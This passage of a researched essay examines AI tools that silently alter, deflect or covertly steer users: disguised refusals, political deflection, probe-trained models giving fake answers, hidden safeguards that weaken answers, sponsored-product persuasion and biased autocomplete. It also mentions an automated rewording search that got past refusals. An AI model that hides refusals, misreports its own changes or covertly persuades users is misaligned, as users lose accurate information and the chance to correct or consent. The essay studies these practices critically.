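Most refusals are open when the request is plainly harmful. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, including GPT-5.3, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the models declined about 77% of the time. GPT-5.5 classified 90% of these refusals as explicit and the other 10%, about 8% of all replies, as implicit, meaning the user had to infer the refusal. On a sample that people also classified, its labels matched theirs on this distinction in 76 of 77 cases.

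An implicit refusal isn't always concealed. If a model answers a request for a threatening letter with three paragraphs on resolving conflict, most users would understand that it had refused, even though it never wrote "I can't". But the 10% leaves out some replies that could be more misleading. A further 4% of all replies delivered a recognizable part of what the user had requested. The study counted these as a kind of compliance and did not check whether the model had admitted leaving out the rest.

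The prompts also make this a favorable test, because a model can easily recognize a request about violent crime and refuse it openly. A model that softens a complaint or drops a line from an advertisement may never classify the change as a refusal, so the 10% figure can't be applied to ordinary editing.

Models decline less openly in some languages than in others. For *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organizing a petition or writing a statement about a policy. They set otherwise identical requests in China, in a foreign democracy or in a fictional place. When they asked in English, four models developed in China explicitly refused 86.1% of the requests set in China and 24.0% of those set in the foreign democracy. Four American models showed a smaller gap in the same direction,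 refusing 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set in the foreign democracy.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with the Chinese-developed models in Chinese. Deflections made up 23.0% of the political answers, compared with 2.2% in English. In a deflection, the model neither gives the requested help nor refuses outright. It may, for instance, point the user to official channels or qualify its answer so heavily that it says little. The Chinese-language figure is preliminary because the researchers had not yet resolved disagreements between the two AI reviewers that coded the answers.

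A person who asks for a plan for a petition drive and gets a paragraph about following the law knows that she didn't get a plan. Heavily qualified help is harder to recognize as deflection, because she may conclude that the subject is complicated or that the model isn't very good. An auditor who counted only explicit refusals would miss both and overestimate how helpful the models were in Chinese.

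The pattern may be partly deliberate, since Chinese rules from 2023 require AI providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. But the experiment measured only what the models did. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, it can't separate the effects of regulation from those of training data or general safety training, and it doesn't show that anyone chose deflection over refusal.

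### A chicken recipe in place of a refusal

One experiment shows how training can produce apparent compliance even when nobody asks for it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) started with two small models that would carry out harmful requests: a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed and an early Mistral model with no built-in moderation. Both models were then trained with probes, simple classifiers used here to detect signs of harmful content in a model's internal activity.

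For each piece of text the model generated, a probe produced a score z, with positive values indicating harm. The training penalty for a single probe was the average of

max(0, 1 + z)

The penalty was zero whenever z was −1 or lower, so the model avoided it by keeping its internal activity well on the harmless side. A second penalty discouraged changes to the model's behavior on ordinary requests. Neither penalty specified what the model should do with a harmful request.

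Training with probes that the researchers kept updating made the models much less harmful, but the models almost never refused. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of replies to harmful prompts in the versions selected for further testing. Instead, the models redirected the user, produced text that looked like an answer but contained no usable instructions, or lapsed into broken text. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, one model said that a "bomb" can be an exceptionally delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

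Anyone would notice that the fajitas weren't what they had requested, but a user given instructions that look complete may find out that they don't work only by trying them. That is welcome when the request is dangerous and much less so when the probe misjudges a harmless one. The result shows why scoring only the harmfulness of an output is not enough to produce an honest refusal, but it comes from small models in an artificial setup and doesn't show how commercial chatbots behave.

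The same method had a different effect on a third model, Qwen3-14B, which became more open about disagreement when the researchers trained it against probes for dishonesty. When asked for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model made up a conspiracy. The trained model told the user that the claim was false but that it could still help structure a persuasive argument. Honesty rose from 0.47 to as much as 0.75 on a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure.

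### The costs of refusing, hiding and disclosing

An open refusal stops the user's work and can insult people who have done nothing wrong. Li and colleagues found that 70% of refusals gave ethical reasons, which blames the request, while only 6% cited the model's own rules. Even in replies about suicide and self-harm, about 40% described the request or its purpose as wrong, although clinical guidance recommends a nonjudgmental approach. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in 4% or fewer.

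Much of this is a problem of tone, which developers can fix without hiding anything. A tool can decline without lecturing by saying, "I can't put a racial preference in the ad, but here's the rest." In Li and colleagues' data, 39% of refusals already included some substantive alternative help.

Silently changing a request avoids the insult of an open refusal, but the user may misunderstand the answer and act on it. Apart from any question of consent or manipulation, this is a practical problem because she doesn't know to rephrase the request, ask another tool or report a mistake.

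Disclosure has a cost of its own when the user is malicious, because, as Anthropic argued about Fable, people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits. Whether that outweighs the benefit depends on who triggers the safeguard. Let q be the share of affected users who are harmless, L the average loss to a harmless user from being misled, and H the average extra harm from alerting a malicious one. Disclosure is then the better policy if

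q × L > (1 − q) × H

If 95% of affected users are harmless, secrecy is worthwhile only when H is more than 19 times L. For a roommate advertisement, H is close to zero, since the user gains nothing dangerous from learning that the model won't write a racial exclusion. For help with a biological weapon, H could be enormous and could easily exceed 19 times L. A visible safeguard might also affect more harmless people, if Anthropic was right that a hidden one can be narrower.

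Hiding a refusal may also protect less than it seems to. Liu and colleagues ran an automated search that reworded refused political requests, with up to 64 attempts for each. In preliminary results, it eventually obtained the content in 74.5% of the cases that the Chinese-developed models had first refused in English. Another model judged whether each answer delivered what was requested, so a vague answer that hid a refusal would have counted as a failure and prompted another attempt.

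A silent change works best on people who can't tell a weak answer from a good one. Some of them are would-be attackers with little expertise, which is the strongest argument for secrecy. Many more are ordinary users asking about an unfamiliar subject, who may rely on the answer because they can't tell it is weak.

Developers can also choose partial disclosure. A model can reveal that it left something out, what it left out, or the rule that led it to do so, and each step gives an attacker more useful information. Anthropic's constitution asks only that Claude be open about not helping. OpenAI's rule about being explicit likewise has an exception for privileged information. An airline's chatbot with confidential instructions not to discuss competitors could tell a customer that it can't compare fares with other airlines, without reciting the instructions. The customer then knows to check the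 other fares herself.

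## Whether users notice

Unless a tool discloses a change, the user has to find it herself. She might notice that a particular word is different, that the tool's changes lean one way, or that her own views or habits have shifted since she began using it. Each takes different evidence. Suppose a novelist writes in dialect and the tool changes "been finished" to "has finished". She can see that change by checking her manuscript, if she still has it. To see that the tool favors standard English, she needs many edits, including some that could have gone the other way. To see that she now writes less dialect herself, she needs a record of how she used to write.

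### Changes to a person's own text

Few studies have directly tested whether writers notice silent changes to their own words. The obvious experiment would return people's messages to them with a known number of changes and ask them to identify each one. The closest studies measured something slightly different.

In the British study of political paragraphs, Röttger and colleagues asked writers to edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion. They had just written their own paragraph on the same proposal, yet they edited only 23% of the AI versions, and most of those edits were minor. When asked separately, most writers objected to AI making their political views seem more extreme, but their views did seem more extreme to readers of the AI-assisted paragraphs.

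A writer who leaves a paragraph unedited may have missed the difference, or may have noticed it and not minded. The researchers tried to separate these explanations in a follow-up with 669 new writers, some of whom had to acknowledge a pop-up warning, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings didn't change how often people edited or how often they preferred the AI version. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation. That seems right for ignorance of the general risk, but a writer can know that AI tends to exaggerate and still miss a sentence that exaggerates her view.

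Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested noticing more directly, though not with people's own writing. Fifty participants compared pairs of AI answers, chose the better one and then justified their choice. Four times for each participant, the justification page showed the rejected answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The substitute described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

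People probably remember their own sentences better than an AI answer they have just skimmed, so 91% may be too high for edited messages. But Wu replaced the entire answer, while an editing tool may change only one word. Nine participants also noticed more than they reported, flagging no swaps during the task but describing the trick in a questionnaire afterward.

Changes that look like improvements may be especially easy to miss. In *Avatar error in your favor*, people played a virtual reality game in which an avatar copied their hand movements, but the software sometimes swapped the avatar's fingers. Participants noticed about 33% of the swaps that introduced a mistake but less than 2% of those that fixed one. In earlier work by Logan and others, which the paper cites, people detected about 85% of inserted errors and 55% of silent corrections. Normalizing edits usually look like corrections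 too, although finger movements are very different from prose.

Writers notice some of the ways a model's style differs from their own. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apology letters, until the drafts sounded right. Some restored British spelling, and one changed "cozy" to "comfortable". By a computer measure of style, the edited texts were still closer to the model's writing than to the participants' unassisted writing, yet participants rated the edited and unassisted texts as equally representative of their style. They may have missed what was left of the model's style, or the software may have measured features that they don't consider part of their own. Their ratings correlated only weakly with the computer measure (0.24), which fits either explanation.

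Users can't rely on recipients to notice an AI tool's changes. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers correctly identified 67% of the human-written posts but only 43% of the AI-altered ones. Even a reader who suspects AI can't tell what the writer originally wrote.

### Biased autocomplete

An autocomplete tool suggests the next few words, and the writer presses a key to accept them. As in the study of writers in India and the United States, the writer can see each suggestion but not the tool's overall lean, so autocomplete is a good way to test whether people notice one.

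*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early experiment, in which 1,506 people in the United States were asked to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant based on GPT-3, with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Of the full sentences the assistant suggested, 86% supported the assigned side.

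People with the favorable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Their opinions also shifted, but less. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The opinion shifts were 0.22 standard deviations for the favorable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, which are small by the usual convention.

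Few participants noticed the bias, and most denied that it had affected their argument. About 34% of those whose own opinion matched the assistant's thought it had, as did about 20% of those who disagreed with the assistant. Only 10% of the first group said the assistant's suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of the second. A lean toward the user's own side is therefore harder to notice than a lean against it. This is a concern for edited posts, because many of the shifts that Tsirtsis and colleagues measured made an existing opinion stronger.

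In March 2026, a team led by Sterling Williams-Ceci that included Jakesch published two further experiments in *Science Advances*, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing. Some wrote alone, some had autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favored testing, and some first read a list of the AI's arguments. The autocomplete group ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the control group on a five-point scale, and autocomplete had a stronger effect than the list.

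Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of autocomplete users who accepted no suggestions. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted none would have started out leaning against the AI's position, which would make their shift more striking.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who received biased suggestions from GPT-4 moved toward the position the suggestions favored, while the control group did not move. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterward. Neither reduced the shift, a result that Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, also describes in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete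 doesn’t just change how you write*.

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of the participants with AI support called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". After a general warning, a writer still has to decide which sentences are slanted and what a fair version would be. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear beside each biased suggestion. The experiments measured only short-term effects, and the researchers deliberately biased the tools, so ordinary autocomplete may shift people's views less.

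People are no better at noticing when a chatbot steers them toward a product. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot. The researchers secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When they instructed the chatbot to promote those books, 61% of people chose one, compared with 22% of search engine users. Only 22% of the people the chatbot tried to persuade thought it was biased, and this fell to 15% when the researchers also instructed it to hide what it was doing.

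When people suspected the persuasive chatbot, about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. The main difficulty was becoming suspicious in the first place. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label raised the study's overall score for identifying promoted books from 18% to 35%. But 55.5% of people still chose a sponsored book, which was not significantly fewer than without the label.

### Why changes are easy to miss

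Most changes by modern tools read well, as "She has finished it" does, so nothing makes the writer stop. Deletions are even harder to notice. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models often removed colloquialisms, anecdotes and examples from student essays, and a paragraph can read well without them.

Many tools also replace the original text with the new version. The writer then has to compare it with her memory of the original, and people generally remember what they meant better than how they phrased it. Someone who wrote "I think this might be a mistake" and reads "I believe this is a mistake" may recognize her own opinion without recalling that she wrote "might".

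Paying more attention wouldn't help some users, such as the tourist who asked for Egyptian Arabic or a deaf viewer reading captions, because they can't read or hear one of the two versions.

Changes can also build up over repeated edits. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing tasks from 52 professional fields. Even the best models had corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content after 20 interactions, through sparse but severe errors. Most of these were probably plain mistakes rather than normalization, but the result suggests keeping the first version of a document as well as the latest one.

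### What twenty messages can reveal

Suppose a tool alters 5% of a person's messages, and whether it alters one message doesn't affect the next. The chance that at least one of n messages contains an alteration is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

If a tool alters 5% of messages, a person who closely compares 20 messages with the originals has a 64% chance of finding at least one alteration. If she only rereads what she sends and notices one alteration in five, she notices something in 1% of messages. Her chance of noticing at least one alteration over 20 messages is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%.

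A user who finds one alteration can't infer a pattern from it, because a careless tool also makes mistakes. If each change were equally likely to go toward the standard form or away from it, five changes would all go the same way about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵), and six would do so about 3% of the time. The user would therefore need to find six changes, all in the same direction, to meet the common 5% threshold.

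| | Compares every message | Notices one alteration in five |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of noticing any alteration in 20 messages | 64% | 18% |
| Average number of messages before she has noticed six | 120 | 600 |

A single change in the other direction would raise the requirement from six changes to nine. Alterations also aren't spread evenly across users. Someone who often writes in a dialect may see far more than average, while a colleague who writes standard English may see none and doubt her account.

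### Methods that reveal a pattern

The simplest method is to compare the two versions with software that marks every difference. This catches changes in wording that a reader would miss, but it doesn't sort them by importance. If a tool has rewritten a whole paragraph, the software will mark nearly everything, and one altered claim can be easy to miss among dozens of harmless substitutions. Someone still has to count how many changes go in each direction. The method also requires the original, which a person reading someone else's captions doesn't have.

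Users can also send paired requests that differ in one feature. For example, a user could submit the same paragraph with "colour" and then with "color" and see which spelling the tool keeps. Kauffman compared "white man" and "black man" on the iPhone keyboard in the same way. Paired requests can show that a feature affects the result even when outsiders can't inspect the software, but not whether the developer chose the standard or the system inherited it.

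*Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) tested whether AI models can check edits. Kaliutau changed one qualifier in each of 80 passages, for example from "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". Each altered sentence appeared once in the otherwise unchanged passage and once in a version where a model had reworded everything else. Four models then judged whether the passage had kept its meaning. All four wrongly approved the change more often when the surrounding text was reworded, by 23 to 60 percentage points.

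It is hard to change only one thing about a text. A review of 24 of Kaliutau's rewrites found possible further shifts in meaning in 20 of them. Those shifts should have made the models more likely to object, so they don't easily explain why the models approved more.

Most AI tools also vary their output at random, so a single pair of outputs can differ by chance. Repeated sampling, which means sending the same request many times and counting the results, deals with this. For *Vipera*, Huang, Eslami and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had tested AI systems and who most often reviewed about ten pictures at once. One had generated about 30 pictures for each of ten occupations. Another said there is a lot you don't notice when "staring at 20 images total", and found it helpful to have software count what was in them. A third warned that such software was right only about 90% of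 the time.

The margin of error depends heavily on the number of samples. If half of 30 pictures of doctors show women, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points. With 300 pictures, it falls to about 6. Something that never appears in 30 pictures could still appear in nearly 10% of the tool's output.

Sampling a tool's outputs can measure a tendency but not show what causes it. A skew in pictures of doctors, for example, could come from a hidden instruction or from the image model. The sign trick on DALL-E 2 was unusually informative because the word added to the prompt appeared in the picture.

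People who can't read a translation can ask a second tool to translate it back. This may reveal a wrong time or a missing "not", but it is much worse at revealing changes in formality or dialect, because the user's language may not mark them. "Vous" and "tu" both come back as "you", and Egyptian and standard Arabic can produce the same English sentence, so the tourist's translation would pass the test. The second tool can also introduce an error, or hide a mistake in the first translation by guessing the intended meaning.

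Logs provide the best evidence of what one program sent to another. A developer who records OpenAI's `revised_prompt` field can compare each image request with its replacement and count the differences over thousands of requests. Ordinary users seldom have such records, though some subscribers identified the model behind ChatGPT's safety routing. A log covers only the steps someone chose to record, so a log of model names alone would have missed the first safeguard on Claude Fable 5.

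### Asking the model what it changed

The easiest way for users to check for changes is to ask the tool what it changed. The answer can be useful if both versions are in the conversation, because the model can compare them. But the model generates this answer by predicting likely words, as it does all its text, rather than by consulting a record of its edits. If another program rewrote the request before passing it to the model, the model can't report the change because it never received the original.

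*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) shows how unreliable models' explanations of their own output can be. While 19 open-weight models answered simple questions, software replaced each "the" in their output with an unrelated word, such as "scarf". The swaps affected every model, making its predictions less certain, but fewer than 0.1% of the replies stated that a word had been substituted. Models that did comment on the odd word tended to blame a typo or the user's question, and one said it had been playful. The test was strange, the models were fairly small, and the software kept corrupting their explanations too. The results are therefore better evidence that models invent causes than of how often the best current models would do so.

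Wu found that some models rely heavily on the text in their context. He told 15 models that they had preferred an answer they had rejected. Nine almost always objected. But when he removed the reasons the models had given for their choices, some became much easier to mislead. DeepSeek-R1's rate of accepting the false claim rose from 1.5% to 52%. Most models also abandoned their real preferences when he pressed them to. So if a user insists that a model changed her tone, it may say it did, whether or not that is true.

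Models can also describe a change accurately and still misjudge it. In one of Kaliutau's tests, an edit had changed "often" to "always" in the sentence "We often mistake familiarity for understanding". A DeepSeek model mentioned the change, called it "minor", and approved the passage.

Models catch more altered passages when asked more specific questions. When Kaliutau told them to check every factual claim, negation, frequency, scope and degree of certainty, wrongful approvals fell by 24 to 76 percentage points. Three of the four models then approved at most one altered passage each, though the fourth still approved 19 of 80. The checklist may also make models too strict. One model using it rejected eight of 77 passages whose only change was an added heading, and Kaliutau didn't test how many good paraphrases the models would reject.

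## What silent changes do to users' autonomy

A writer who never notices a change may never mind it, so it isn't obvious that the change wrongs her. Most arguments that she is wronged appeal to autonomy, a person's capacity to make her own decisions for reasons she accepts. These arguments differ on whether the wrong is her lack of consent, the tool's manipulation of her, or the developer's unchecked power over her words. If nobody chose the standard that the tool applies, one of these objections may be justified while another is not.

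### Consent

A person can accept or reject a change only if she knows about it. The novelist whose editor replaced "She been finished it" with "She has finished it" didn't know, so the new sentence went into her book without her agreement.

People often agree to changes in bulk, which weakens this argument. Someone who asks for help with typos doesn't want to approve each correction. Sunstein (2024) similarly thinks satellite navigation promotes human agency because it helps people reach a destination they prefer. A driver who follows each turn without thinking has given up nothing she cares about. An employee who asks for a polished email may likewise have handed over the wording deliberately and gladly.

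That covers much ordinary editing, but not a tool that changes the destination. The wording of most emails is only a means to something else, such as a meeting on Thursday, whereas the wording of a novel's dialogue is what the writer wants to produce. Drivers can also see each turn as they make it, while few people compare an edited page with the original.

One way to find the limits of what a user has delegated is to ask what she would have wanted. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, who wrote *Nudge* (2008) about steering people's choices without forbidding any of them, say a good nudge makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2024) asks whether this means their judgment before the nudge. For edited text, the answer can depend on whether the user judges before or after the edit. The British writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues often preferred the AI's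 paragraph to their own, yet most objected to AI making their views seem more extreme.

A developer could also reply that a writer who reads the edited page and sends it has agreed to the text, even if she hasn't agreed to the change. In *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, De Marco and Douglas distinguish being able to see an influence from being able to resist it easily. A writer can delete a sentence she dislikes without knowing that a tool wrote it. But participants in Wu's experiment seldom reported that he had swapped the answer they chose, so approving a text on sight is weak evidence that someone would have chosen it. The reply also doesn't apply to a tourist who can't read the translation, since she can't judge the text before using it.

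Thaler and Sunstein's best-known defense of nudging is that influence is unavoidable. Every cafeteria has to put some food first, so opposing all nudges is a "literal non-starter". Similarly, a translator putting "you" into French has to choose "tu" or "vous". The argument holds for gaps in a request, but it is much weaker when the user has already written "colour", because the tool can leave the word alone. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, add that people who deliberately try to change others' behavior take on responsibilities, even if something else would have influenced the choice anyway.

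### Manipulation

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it if she tried. They argue that manipulation does harm even when it leads her toward her own goals, because she no longer understands why she acted. They accept that a large enough benefit can sometimes justify that harm.

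Much silent normalization fits this definition badly. The edit to the novelist's dialogue overrides a decision she has already made about how the character should speak, rather than influencing how she makes it.

The definition fits better when a user acts on what the tool gives her. Claude Fable 5's first safeguard could have given a researcher a weakened answer about AI development. She might then have concluded that her idea didn't work and dropped it. Anthropic intended the weakening and hid it from her, and she had no easy way to check. Susser and colleagues treat deception as a kind of manipulation because it steers people by giving them false beliefs. Biased autocomplete also fits well, at least in the experiments where researchers secretly instructed it to favor one side.

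An inherited standard doesn't meet the definition, because nobody intended it. For example, a keyboard might change "finna" to "finally" only because its training text contained little AAE. Hamilton (2025) explains in *Digital Domination* that the political philosopher Philip Pettit similarly treats interference as unjust only if it is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices. A train passenger who takes your favorite seat without knowing you wanted it does you no injustice, even though he spoils your plan.

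The developer loses this excuse once somebody has counted the edits and shown it the pattern, because leaving the pattern in place is then a decision. If the developer does so because the edits send programmers to its own paid services, a charge of manipulation becomes plausible.

The effect on the user also doesn't depend on anyone's intention. Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, argues that people who pick the first dish in a cafeteria line are not acting fully autonomously, because they are following a rule they couldn't endorse. Nobody thinks that coming first is a good reason to eat something. A writer is in much the same position if they accept "has finished" because it looks more correct, but would reject that as a reason for changing a character's speech. An inherited standard can therefore do some of the harm of manipulation even when nobody is manipulating the user. It is more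 like a product defect than a trick, and companies can owe their customers a warning about defects they never intended.

Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that manipulation does not always reduce autonomy. They imagine a woman, Cordula, who uses an app to free herself from social conventions. The app reminds her of her goals and prompts her to question her habits. She drops several old friends, trains for a triathlon and, on reflection, endorses these changes. Klenk and Hancock think the app has manipulated her even though she is acting autonomously.

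The example isn't decisive. Cordula knows what the app is for, so Susser and colleagues could reply that an influence she can see isn't manipulation in their sense. But Klenk and Hancock also conclude that researchers have to test whether a technology reduces people's autonomy, and can't infer it from the word "manipulation". It is fair to ask the same of anyone who objects to silent edits on these grounds.

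### Power without a check

Pettit's own theory of freedom supports an objection that applies even if no change is harmful. He holds that people are free to the extent that nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in their affairs, which philosophers call freedom as non-domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* illustrates it with enslaved people whose well-meaning master mostly leaves them alone. They are better off than people with a cruel master, but they aren't free, because he could interfere whenever he liked. In Persuasion, Pettit cites the American colonists of the 1760s. The British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax they hated, but declared that it still had the right to impose such taxes.

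Silent edits are trivial compared with slavery or colonial rule, but the theory can allow for that because domination comes in degrees. According to Hamilton, Pettit's definition of domination has three parts. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, "with impunity and at will", in choices the other is in a position to make. A developer that can add a hidden instruction overnight can interfere, and the choice of words in a private message belongs to its writer.

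It is less clear whether developers can do this with impunity, because customers can leave and journalists can embarrass a company. But Anthropic's critics could object to its hidden safeguard only because the system card had described it, and Apple's list of blocked phrases stayed out of public view for years. Secrecy weakens these checks on a company's power, which is the best reason to apply Pettit's theory to silent normalization. It also explains why an apology may not be enough. A company that withdraws a hidden rule may still be free to introduce another in secret, much as Parliament still claimed the power to make laws for the American colonies after it repealed the Stamp Act.

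Some philosophers reply that domination is only an obscure name for the risk of interference, and that customers have little to fear from a company with a good record and a strong interest in keeping them. Pettit answers that making a master kinder is different from reducing the master's power. A company's promise to respect dialect makes it a kinder master, but a record of every edit, which the user can inspect and reverse, reduces its power over her, whatever its intentions.

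Delegated power need not be domination. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return it without a day's notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her a drink, but he doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions and has to answer to her. Similarly, a user could let an editing tool work unsupervised without losing any freedom in Pettit's sense, if it reliably followed her standing order to put everything into formal English.

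The argument is weakest when applied to inherited standards. Hamilton discusses work by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argue that algorithms can't dominate anyone because they have no will. They make an exception for algorithms that only carry out the will of their creators. A hidden instruction comes close to that exception, but a preference that a model picked up from web pages doesn't. If the developer can't reliably remove the preference, then the developer isn't exercising a power at will either, and no one has the control over the text that the user lacks.

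### Speaking as oneself

People are bothered by receiving a competent paragraph that doesn't sound like them, and none of these arguments quite captures why. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wanted to choose the pictures for his walls and write his own lectures even though an art expert or a talented graduate student might do it better. He wanted them to reflect his own taste and powers of analysis. An AI tool can't satisfy that interest by improving the prose, because part of the prose's value is that the user wrote it.

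This interest varies with the text, from strong for wedding vows to close to zero for a parking permit application. It also varies between people. For some, such as the interviewee who wanted software to let her type the way she types, it is a matter of identity.

Tools that favor a standard variety put most of the burden on people who write in other varieties. In the experiment described earlier, Smith and colleagues compared messages in ten varieties of English with ChatGPT's replies. The replies contained 22% fewer features of standard American English than the messages did, and 28% fewer features of standard British English. The loss was more than 84% for each of the other eight varieties, and more than 96% for African American, Jamaican, Scottish and Singaporean English. These were replies from old models, not edits, but an editor with the same tendency would change writing in the two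 standard varieties far less than writing in the others.

The burden includes checking the output. A user who already writes in standard English can skim it, while an AAE speaker who wants to keep her wording has to read every line. She may decide it is easier to write in standard English from the start. Smith and colleagues call this "digital code-switching" and think it may take a psychological toll like that of changing one's speech at work, though they say this needs more research.

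### Good reasons to want standard prose

Standard English can protect a writer from other people's prejudice. Smith and colleagues cite research linking AAE to housing refusals for people who "sounded Black". In the British study, readers judged AI-assisted writers to be more educated and better paid. If a tool's edit gets someone a flat viewing or a job interview, it helps them more than a respectful note about dialect would.

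Webb-Davies argues that using AI to meet such expectations is "both rational and ethical". She describes it as compensation for an unfair demand, not a way to avoid thinking. Writing standard English takes some people, including many working-class and neurodivergent writers, much more time and effort than others, on top of the work of having something to say. She accepts that AI may make writing more uniform, but points out that schools have been doing the same for more than a century. After her talks, staff and students tell her that they use AI in this way but can't admit it for fear of punishment.

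This is a strong case against discouraging such help, and against making a tool preserve dialect whether or not the user wants it to. But it doesn't justify changing text silently, because the writers Webb-Davies describes know what they are asking for, and a tool could give them all standard prose and still report what it had changed.

A better argument for silence is that it protects writers who don't know the risk. An applicant may not realize that an employer will hold a sentence against her, and a silent edit spares her both the rejection and the lecture. A note saying "changed to standard English" could also make her self-conscious, as red underlines did for one of Basoah and colleagues' interviewees. But silence also keeps her from learning how employers may read her sentences, which she will need to know when she writes without the tool. A neutral note, such as "Some employers expect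 'has finished' here", gives her the same protection and lets her decide whether to make the change.

Individual choices can also add up to a result that few people want. If most applicants who speak a dialect apply in standard English, the few who don't will stand out more, and employers will have less reason to get used to variety. Webb-Davies blames the institutions that reward standard English and thinks they must either accept AI's help in producing it or stop demanding it.

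### Could the developer defend it openly?

Thaler and Sunstein test nudges with what the philosopher John Rawls called the publicity principle, which also helps to sort these cases. In their version, a government should not adopt a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its citizens. They recommend the principle to private companies as well. The answers below are judgments, and a developer might dispute some of them.

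| Practice | Could the developer defend it openly? | Would users know when it happened to them? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing "teh" to "the" | Easily | Usually |
| Keeping slurs out of swipe typing | Yes | Rarely |
| Keeping "Kashmir dispute" out of swipe typing | With difficulty | Rarely |
| Varying who appears in pictures of firefighters | Yes | Not from one picture |
| Putting a character's dialect into standard English during a typo check | With difficulty | Only by comparing the texts |
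| Secretly weakening answers about AI development | Anthropic tried, then apologized | No |

The test is good at exposing rules that a company keeps secret because they would look bad. It is less useful for inherited standards, because the company has no policy to defend until somebody discovers the pattern. After that, the company can at least explain why it has left the pattern in place.

Passing the test doesn't make a practice acceptable. Hansen and Jespersen object that a thoroughly paternalistic government could willingly defend its policies. Thaler and Sunstein themselves reject subliminal advertising even when the advertiser has announced it in advance, because it is "invisible and thus impossible to monitor". OpenAI's general announcement about safety routing in ChatGPT had the same weakness.

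*Transparency and nudging* explains Bovens's distinction between two kinds of openness. An organization can disclose its general use of nudges in public records, or it can make each nudge apparent to the person it affects at the time. Hansen, in *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics*, sets a demanding standard for the second kind. People must be able to work out from the intervention itself who is influencing them, why and by what means. Google's inclusive-language suggestions come close to meeting this standard. OpenAI's revised image prompts show what changed but not always why, and only to people whose app displays them.

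Applying the stricter standard to everything would rule out some useful practices. Hansen and Jespersen mention stripes painted across a Chicago road before a dangerous curve, which make drivers feel they are speeding up. Few drivers work out the trick or would want the city to remove the stripes. The case for telling people about each change is much stronger when it affects something they wrote and will send under their own names.

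### Eight weeks of covert argument

The manipulation argument would matter most if hidden influence could easily change what people believe. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* with 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to a custom chatbot. For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a version secretly instructed to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Everyone else used the ordinary chatbot, and some of them finished with one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

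| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on a three-question opinion scale | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

Covert argument may therefore have had no effect on support for the payment, and the result on the full scale was only just distinguishable from zero.

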